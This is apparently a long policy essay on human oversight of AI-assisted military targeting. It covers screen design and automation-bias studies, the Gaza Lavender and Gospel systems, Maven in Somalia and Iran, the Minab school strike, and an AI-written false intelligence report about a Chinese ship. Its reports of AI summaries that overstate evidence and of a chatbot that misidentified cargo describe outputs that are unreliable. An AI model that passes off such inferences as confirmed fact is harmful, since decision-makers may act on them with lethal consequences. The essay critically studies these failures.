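It would be more useful to show crews which information the system has measured and which it has inferred than to tell them to trust the computer more. More trust might prevent another Vincennes but cause another Patriot shootdown. The airliner's altitude was a measurement in the Vincennes case, but the label "F-14" was an inference, as was "anti-radiation missile" in the Patriot case. A screen could show the basis for each label beside it, such as "one IFF reply, four minutes ago, not repeated", and flag any label that doesn't fit the object's measured speed and path. Neither change would take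 much of a crew's time, though the crew would still have to know what the warning meant.

### What the Pentagon requires and UNIDIR found

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets three requirements for interfaces. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing what they have to do and what the system will do. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive separately asks for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Scharre (2023) notes that this is often a problem with deep learning.

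These are sensible requirements, but a Patriot screen could meet all three and still mislead its crew. The crew might know which mode the system was in, what it would do next and how to stop it, without knowing why it had classified a Tornado as a missile. The three requirements don't cover the age of the data or what else an object might be.

Puscas drew on published research and interviews with eight experts. Much of the research concerned cars and aviation, so the study is better evidence of what specialists have learned about automation than of how well any particular weapon's screen works. Puscas concludes that operators must be able to observe what a system is doing, predict what it will do and direct it. Designers who take "readily understandable" to mean "simple" may hide complexity that the operator needs to know about. Simplification helped in one case because it came from studying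 the work of drone operators. The operators mainly wanted to point the camera where the mission required, so designers relieved them of directly controlling the aircraft's movements.

Puscas also warns that, as in aviation, operators of a reliable system may be unprepared to take over when it fails. Alerts can prompt them to check the system, but operators stay more attentive if they have real work to do, such as searching for particular objects or investigating anomalies. Puscas suggests that a system should also be able to signal that it lacks information or needs human input. Even a good interface can't compensate for poor training.

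### Design remedies and their evidence

Most of the experiments on specific remedies took place outside military targeting. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with designs in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Their 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with only showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

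Judging first can also make people stubborn. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method also gives an army a record of what reviewers would have decided alone. Without it, the army can't easily tell whether the software is improving their judgement or replacing it.

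The case for showing the source and age of data rests more on accidents than on experiments. On the *Vincennes*, the F-14 label did not show that it depended on a single reply. Out-of-date records also contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab. A date is easy to add to the screen, but it has to be the date when someone last checked the facts. If a clerk copies an old entry into a new database, the screen may show today's date beside ten-year-old information.

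Stated confidence is harder to get right. Puscas asks what an officer should do with an 87 percent probability that a target is legitimate, and what the other 13 percent means. The same figure may seem more worrying when it is shown as 13 percent uncertainty. Still, Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People need some knowledge that the AI lacks to correct it when its confidence is low. It might therefore be more useful for a screen to show what kinds of mistakes the system makes at a given score, for example that 9 of the 13 objects it mislabelled were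 long trailers.

Explanations can make misplaced trust worse. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Puscas warns that explanations can persuade people to accept outputs that need more checking, reinforce a wrong idea of how the system works, and add to the workload in combat.

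Explanations have worked better for examining a model before anyone relies on it. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use with the network that had learned to detect snow instead of wolves. They showed its answers to 27 people who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. The researchers then showed which parts of each picture had affected its answer, using LIME, a method that changes parts of an input and measures how the output changes. After that, only 3 trusted the network. An army could use explanations the same way during testing, when people have time to compare many cases. An officer with one target and a minute to decide is much more likely to treat the explanation as another reason to approve.

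Warnings are a weak safeguard because users can dismiss them. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. Tesla added more prominent alerts to two million cars in December 2023, and regulators opened an investigation into that update four months later. In hospitals, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one. A forced check is stronger because the reviewer must do something, such as open the latest picture, before approving a target. It will probably work better if it appears only when there is a specific reason for doubt.

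A second reviewer should see the evidence before learning what the software or the first reviewer decided. The reviewer who caught half the errors among 1,000 nominations still approved 50 wrong targets. If a second, equally good reviewer independently checked the approved targets, the number of wrong ones would fall to 25, but the number of sound ones would also fall, from 855 to about 812. However, Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as people working alone to make errors of omission and commission. Training about automation bias reduced only the errors of commission. On the *Vincennes*, three other people supported the false report of a descent, and the inquiry couldn't establish that they had reached this conclusion independently.

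There is less direct evidence for limits on volume. Puscas reports that error rates rise with time spent on repetitive or supervisory tasks, even among well-chosen and trained people. Limiting how many jobs each person does may matter just as much. The officer who passed on the false report also had to talk on the radio, and the US Department of Defense inquiry recommended relieving the officer of that job. A targeting cell could cap each reviewer's queue and end shifts before accuracy drops, but it would have to measure accuracy to know when that happens.

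### When the screen writes in sentences

A language model's summary can leave out the doubts in the original report. If an analyst writes "possible launcher, one source, not confirmed", and a model summarises this as "a launcher in the barn threatens the depot", the commander has no reason to suspect that the analyst was unsure. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared summaries of scientific texts by ten language models with summaries by people. The odds that a summary made broader claims than the original supported were nearly five times as high for the models as for people. Newer models may do better, and military reports differ from scientific papers, but an army could run the same comparison on its own documents.

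Links to sources help only if the sources support the text. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in 2023 and found that the cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences. The answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. These engines are old now, but the result shows why an interface shouldn't present a list of references as proof. It could show the exact supporting passage next to each claim and mark sentences for which it found none. It could also group reports that share an original source, so that one intercepted call quoted in three documents doesn't look like three confirmations.

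The wording of an answer can affect how much people rely on it. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with an AI's answers. When an answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately overall. Such phrases help only if they appear when the model is more likely to be wrong. If every answer began with one, officers would soon learn to ignore them.

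### One barn on two screens

Suppose a rocket truck really was in the barn last night. A drone photographed it at 21:40, and the software gave the image a launcher score of 0.92. The truck left at 02:00, and a farmer has since parked a grain trailer in the doorway. Another drone took a blurred picture at 05:50, and the software gave that one a launcher score of only 0.58. At 06:15 the case reaches a reviewer.

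| | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | The one with the highest score, with a box and no date | The newest one, without a box |
| First step | Approve or refuse | State what is in the doorway |
| Evidence | "Three sources" | Each source with its age |
| Confidence | "Launcher, 92%" | Both scores, and the objects most often confused with launchers |
| Approval | One click | Unavailable if all the evidence for a movable target is more than an hour old |
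| Refusal | Two menus and a written reason | One click, or a request for another look |

On the first screen, the reviewer sees a sharp picture of a rocket truck that matches the label. The three sources, which are this picture, a radar track of rockets and a radio call, agree because they all describe the previous evening. The reviewer approves the barn as a target after half a minute. More skill at recognising launchers would not have helped, because the picture does show a launcher.

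The second screen starts with the blurred picture from 05:50. The reviewer sees something long under the roof and selects "cannot tell". The recommendation then appears, with all three supporting sources more than eight hours old. The screen doesn't allow approval, so the reviewer asks for another look. A drone flies lower and photographs the trailer. The reviewer rejects the target and records why, so that the same barn doesn't return to the queue an hour later because of the old picture.

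The second screen would not catch every error. If the truck had left at 06:00, after the newest picture, the screen might have shown a real launcher and evidence only minutes old. It also could not show that a family was in the farmhouse if nobody had collected that information. The screen can also cause harm, because if the truck had still been in the barn, the extra flight might have given its crew time to leave and fire at the depot again. A commander would have to decide how recent the evidence must be for each type of target, since a bridge doesn't need a new picture every hour.

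### The cost of checking

Commanders can object that checks like these take time they don't have. If the second screen added 90 seconds to each of 1,000 targets a day, it would create 25 hours of extra work, enough to require roughly one more reviewer on duty around the clock. A cell of 20 could handle the extra work, but a lone reviewer with 86 seconds per target would get through about 490 targets a day instead of 1,000. Some checks may take less time than they seem to. The radiologists in Fogliato's study took no longer when they had to give their own answer first.

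Missile defence crews have no time for such checks. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would protect them without asking the crew to do more during an attack.

Habit is a more serious problem than time, because a check can stay on the screen long after people have stopped thinking about it. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent at eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist. Ontario, Canada, later required hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals there, by David Urbach and colleagues, found no significant fall in deaths. The studies differed in other ways, but one plausible explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

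Planted errors could test reviewers in exercises and might also keep them alert in daily work. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find objects in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Adding false targets to a reviewer's queue would give the reviewer errors to find more often. The software would have to remove every planted target after the review, before anyone could send it to a weapon crew.

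## What AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran shows

The public evidence about AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran is unusually detailed, but much of it comes from unnamed officers or from counts of the dead, and the armed forces keep the records that could confirm it. Unlike researchers who plant errors in a reviewer's queue and so know which targets are wrong, outsiders in a war learn about wrong targets from survivors, reporters and leaks. They hardly ever find out what the reviewer saw on the screen.

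### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the Israeli military used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. One of them, Gospel, which the military openly acknowledges using, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The military said on its website in November 2023 that Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. The match rate is a poor measure of the analyst's work, because an analyst who approved every recommendation would match perfectly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the system produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

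Lavender rates people, and most of what the public knows about it comes from leaks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for those characteristics, and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known fighter or often changing phones or addresses, which civilians also do when they flee bombing, could raise the score. Officers chose the score above which someone counted as a suspected fighter.

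| | The unnamed officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender did | It marked up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters | It is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Errors | A check of several hundred names found about 90% correct | It has published no error rate |
| Human review | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | Analysts must verify every target independently |
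| Civilian deaths | Commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 for one junior fighter | Officers weigh expected harm separately for each strike |

The military also denied using AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a talk that a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, later reported by the Guardian. The colonel described a machine-learning tool that started with known members of a group, looked for similar people, ranked them and applied a threshold, but insisted that people made the decisions. The military may be right that its rules never allowed an attack on someone merely for being on the list, but the officers complained that in the first weeks of the war, being on it was nearly enough to justify an attack in practice.

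If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of these people were not fighters. But the rate is uncertain, mainly because it depends on who counted as a fighter. One source said that the engineers had used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A checker who shared their definition would have marked such names as correct. The rate would also have changed each time officers lowered the threshold to get more names. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a sample of 300 would put the rate within about three percentage points. Nobody outside the military can work out the true rate without the sample and the criteria.

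The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name reviewed dozens of junior targets a day and mainly checked that the person was a man. That check would have missed every man Lavender marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one reviewer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

Later reporting casts doubt on whether 20-second reviews were the general practice. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Finding such evidence usually takes longer than listening to a voice, unless it is already in the file. But a soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Review probably varied a great deal between units, and public evidence cannot show what was typical.

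The limits commanders set on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the length of the review. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the afternoon of October 7, Israel's high command let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars, officers could usually strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and they were rarely allowed to strike if they expected ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

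Suppose an army attacks 100 people from such a list in their homes, with a limit of 15 bystander deaths per target. If a tenth of the names are wrong, ten of the targets are not fighters. Even if every name is right, the limit permits up to 1,500 other deaths. Few strikes would reach the limit, but a perfectly accurate Lavender would not lower it, because people set it. People also chose to attack suspects at home, where their families were.

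### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon sent Maven's image-recognition software to Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. American special forces there were fighting the armed group al-Shabaab with raids and drone strikes. Engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

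*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-recording group Airwars, used this date to compare American strikes in Somalia before and after the software arrived. It found that civilian harm rose afterwards and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

Sorting strikes by date cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other changes, and two large changes happened at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Experts warned that looser standards could also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, which would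 hide some of the harm.

The number of strikes also grew, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to US Africa Command. If every strike had carried the same risk to civilians, harm would have risen by 80 percent between 2017 and 2019 even if software had played no part. Civilian death counts are also disputed. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, and Amnesty International accused it of lying, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Amnesty had investigated only five of more than 100 strikes and found 14 civilian deaths.

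The looser rules were in force without Maven only between March and December 2017, and there were at most 35 strikes in those months. With so few strikes, one bad strike could double the death toll. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven's detections, in the same months and under the same rules. The military would have to run it, because it has not disclosed which strikes the software supported. The Somalia analysis therefore can't show that AI killed more civilians. It does count against people who promised that AI would make strikes more precise, since they have published no such comparison either.

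Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

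Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men inside were dangerous. If Maven had also missed the vehicle, the men would probably have got home. A more sensitive detector gives commanders more of these decisions to make, even if it never mistakes a car for something else.

The military sometimes does not know whether AI was used in a strike. Weeks after American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official spoke proudly of using AI to help identify the targets. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. A spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting for one of those strikes, which killed a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.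 Investigators will rarely find evidence of AI use if nobody records when analysts use it.

### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 involved AI on a much larger scale. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it, according to CSIS. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters.

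On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and teachers were waiting with the children for parents to arrive. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that area too.

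The published death tolls differ. Those in the table come from Cohen's July 2026 CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a letter by Democratic senators published on the U.S. Senate website (2026), and the Airwars casualty record (2026).

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
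| The senators' letter, in July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Airwars, in October | At least 157 | 123 |

The state media figure may come from a misunderstanding, because 168 was an early count of all the dead. The prosecutor later corrected that count to 156. Airwars has the most reliable number, because its researchers identified all 157 people by name and looked for sources other than the prosecutor's list.

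The United States has not formally admitted that it hit the school, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Cohen's sources said that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment indicated that American forces were responsible. Israel denied involvement, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

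### Two warnings

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it, an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer confirms. Satellite pictures show that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis cited by Air Force Times. A Reuters investigation republished in The Business Standard found that the school had its own website and had been active online for years. American military databases still listed the site as a Guard facility.

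An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that report and Amnesty's dates are both right, even imagery that old should have shown the wall.

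Senior officers did receive a second, more general warning that much of the intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN reporting relayed by Common Dreams. They approved the strikes anyway, which two of Cohen's sources put down to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

These accounts come from unnamed sources and second-hand reports, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them. But they fit the physical evidence, and President Trump has called old intelligence or a mistake by American forces a "possible" explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The school's website supports that argument, because a search that a reporter could do from a desk was clearly feasible for an intelligence service.

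Analysts normally build the list of fixed targets like this one over years, and military lawyers examine it, former officials told Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures. It is unclear whether anyone did so in Minab. The reviewers were also busy, since planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

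The Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Air Force Times reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required, lost about 90 percent of its people, and that CENTCOM's civilian casualty team shrank from ten people to one. The Daily Herald reports that more than 45 senators complained about the cuts after the strike. No public evidence shows that a full team would have looked at this building, but one person could hardly have checked hundreds of new locations.

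### Maven's part, and the inquiry

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. None of them has said publicly whether the school's entry went through Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets and that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources also attribute the mistake to people.

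Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Cooper said in March that humans always make the final decision to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Both statements could be true even if Maven had ranked the school highly and recommended a missile for it. Maven's map marks schools as places not to strike only if the data identify them as schools. If the entry went through Maven, the software would have treated the school as a naval building because people had recorded it as one. The public evidence establishes neither that AI chose the school nor that AI had nothing to do with it.

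The Pentagon's inquiry could settle this. A general from outside CENTCOM led it and submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, but O'Connor found that the Pentagon had released no findings by November 26. An American official told Cohen that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

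The usual intelligence review had not begun by early July either. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always carries out a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered it for Minab and called this unprecedented. The American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed and thought that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A year earlier, a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

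According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Other commanders were still approving strikes in Iran and could have used that information to avoid the same mistake. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine made the decision.

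### More checks by machine

CENTCOM changed its procedures after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts use more public information, such as websites, and must refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an analyst still has to fix a wrong entry at its source.

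These changes address what went wrong in Minab more directly than most proposals. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because it can compare thousands of pictures and search the web for every address. Lewis is less hopeful and warns that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. In Lewis's experience, armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

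An automated check can add to human judgement or replace it, depending on how people treat the targets it doesn't flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong because of old data. The software flags 8 of them, along with 5 percent of the sound ones, for a total of about 58. At half an hour per target, reviewing the flagged ones would take 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But two wrong targets remain among the 942 without a flag, and officers may approve those faster because the software has checked them.

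The check also has to use different evidence from that behind the original entry. Software that compared the school's entry with the same old database would have found no error. Adding websites and newer pictures is therefore probably the most valuable change. Nobody outside the military can tell how well the new checks work, because the Pentagon has not published how many wrong targets they have caught or missed.

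The pressure for speed continues. Four months after the strike, Tucker (2026) reported on another such system in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. If the time saved by automated checks goes into producing more targets, reviewers will be as rushed as before.

### What each remedy would have changed

Sceptics would have given the reviewers more time. In Gaza, this would probably have saved lives if analysts had used it to look for a second piece of evidence about each man on the list. In Minab, analysts had already had years. A reviewer who spent another half hour on the old file would only have learned more about a naval base, but a five-minute web search could have revealed the school. Commanders could also have waited, because the target was a building and could not move, though surprise does matter on the first day of a war. By July, according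 to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that American forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

The treaty rules under discussion in Geneva would have made little difference, because they cover autonomous weapons and humans approved these strikes. The ideas behind meaningful human control apply better. Roff and Moyes require accurate information about the context of an attack, and nobody who approved the Minab strike seems to have had it. Tracing also fails, because the analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the targets, and the commanders who knew that the intelligence was old apparently did not know about a school. A more useful rule would forbid a strike on a building unless someone had confirmed its current use within a set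 number of days. The duty of precaution arguably already requires this check, but a fixed limit would make it much harder to skip for expediency.

The American standard leaves such choices to commanders, and commanders made the worst ones in both wars. In Gaza they raised the limit on civilian deaths, and in Iran they went ahead despite the warnings. The crew that launched the missiles at Minab relied on their colleagues' checks, as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot did. Defenders of the standard can reply that these commanders judged badly and that no standard prevents this. But a military that trusts its commanders has to find out when they were wrong, and the Pentagon has kept its findings about Minab secret.

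A better interface might have saved the school. If the analyst's tool had been connected to the target database, the 2019 note would have appeared beside the target. In a July 2026 letter, a U.S. senator asked what formal procedures exist for handling such concerns. Commanders bypassed a warning about the age of the intelligence, so showing its age would not have been enough. The system would have had to block approval until someone confirmed the building's use, or until a named officer accepted the risk in writing. In the Syrian raid, a label such as "vehicle, occupants unknown" would have taken no extra time to read, though the commander may have understood anyway that the occupants were unknown.

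Training looks weakest as a remedy in these cases, because the people in charge often knew about the problem. The Israeli officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and the American commanders knew that their intelligence was old. A course on error rates would have told them little new. The analysts who kept reviewing the school might have gained more from practice comparing satellite images taken over time.

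## What politicians need in order to supervise military AI

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials learned that the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their four unnamed sources thought it had "almost started a war".

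According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other as it circulated in the military. Officials caught the error when they went back to the underlying intelligence. Why they did so is not public, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

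If the report had reached a defence minister or president who had to approve the boarding, they could have asked who had read the manifest itself, which claims came from an intercept and which from the chatbot, and whether any second source was independent of the first. They could also have asked how long the decision could wait. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day, so unless this ship was close to port, a navy could have followed it while someone checked the claims.

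None of these questions requires technical knowledge, but it would have helped to remember that when targets are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If, say, one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, a chatbot that wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. A president who understood this would want the chatbot's report checked before any aircraft took off.

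Keating recalls that the United States and China had agreed in 2024 not to give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That agreement would not have applied here, because people made every decision about the ship. Political supervision has to start much earlier, with the evidence that leaders receive. People disagree about whether politicians mainly lack the knowledge, the information or the power to do this.

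### Teaching leaders, and paying people to disagree

Leaders deciding whether to go to war rarely see the software. They receive its output as part of someone's assessment, which may leave out the doubts about it. Advocates of AI literacy therefore want ministers and their advisers, as well as commanders, to know where models tend to fail. Unfamiliar cases are a particular problem in decisions about war, because a model can learn from thousands of pictures of trucks but from very few examples of a government about to invade its neighbour.

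Many advocates of AI literacy accept that it is necessary but not sufficient. Trained people can become overconfident, busy ministers skip courses, and an official who notices an error still needs someone who will listen. These advocates also want institutions to create "challenge functions", people whose job is to question the assumptions and recommendations from analysts and their machines. One example is a red team, an independent group that attacks a plan to find its weaknesses.

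Some of the teaching already exists. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs a boot camp for congressional staff, a sensible audience because they read the documents and draft the questions. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of rival states and decide how to use AI. Its designers could adapt it so that players receive a false AI-written report during a crisis. Britain's defence laboratory has commissioned science fiction about future threats, including a story in which over-eager commanders break the laws of war while experimenting with AI.

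The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, suggested in 2024 that experts should offer leaders a short briefing just before any high-stakes meeting that depends heavily on AI-assisted intelligence. This timing would avoid the problem of people forgetting what they learned in courses. But the institute proposed that the briefings be optional, so a minister who felt no need for one could skip it.

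There is little direct evidence that any of this makes politicians better at spotting bad machine advice. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other errors of judgement. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game that taught people about biases such as looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe. It reduced these biases by about a third immediately and by nearly a quarter two months later. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6 to 11 percent more accurate. So short lessons can have lasting effects, but neither experiment tested automation bias, and the participants were under much less pressure than a minister in a crisis.

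Governments could run a better test. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament, has asked 1,300 civil servants questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. The organisers could give half the participants a course on AI, show everyone machine forecasts that are sometimes wrong, and see whether the trained half notices more mistakes.

Challenge functions have a longer but mixed record. Challengers can be wrong, and leaders can use them to get the answer they want. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, review its estimates of Soviet military power. The group accused the agency of complacency and pushed it towards more alarming estimates, but several of Team B's claims proved exaggerated. Before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon policy office produced its own assessments of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Its head, Douglas Feith, defended this as healthy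 criticism of the CIA. The Pentagon's inspector general later called the work inappropriate, partly because it did not make clear how far it departed from the intelligence agencies' view.

After the Chilcot inquiry criticised the flawed intelligence behind the Iraq war, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018 that encouraged everyone involved in planning to raise a "reasonable challenge". Since 2022 it has also had an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which runs red teams and war games. The Pentagon had an older office that did similar work, but US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to close in March 2025, which shows that such offices depend on the leaders whose assumptions they are supposed to question.

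Challenge teams also work less well if everyone knows the critic is playing a part. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone had only been told to argue the other side. A challenge team might do better if it looked for people who already doubted a recommendation and made sure leaders heard them.

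People raised doubts before the strike on the school in Minab, but no one had to answer them. A challenge function would need the right to a written reply, and perhaps the right to delay irreversible decisions. In the ship case, a much simpler check might have been enough, such as requiring a second person to read the original source before anyone circulates a report that AI helped to write. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the American military and intelligence agencies.

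Software could help challenge analysts' findings. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, has been developing a system that reads analysts' draft reports, suggests evidence they overlooked and points out weak reasoning. Using AI a second time to check a finding would be better than using it to make an unchecked finding look official. But like the new checks in Maven, the system would need sources the analyst had not used.

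### What lawmakers are allowed to see

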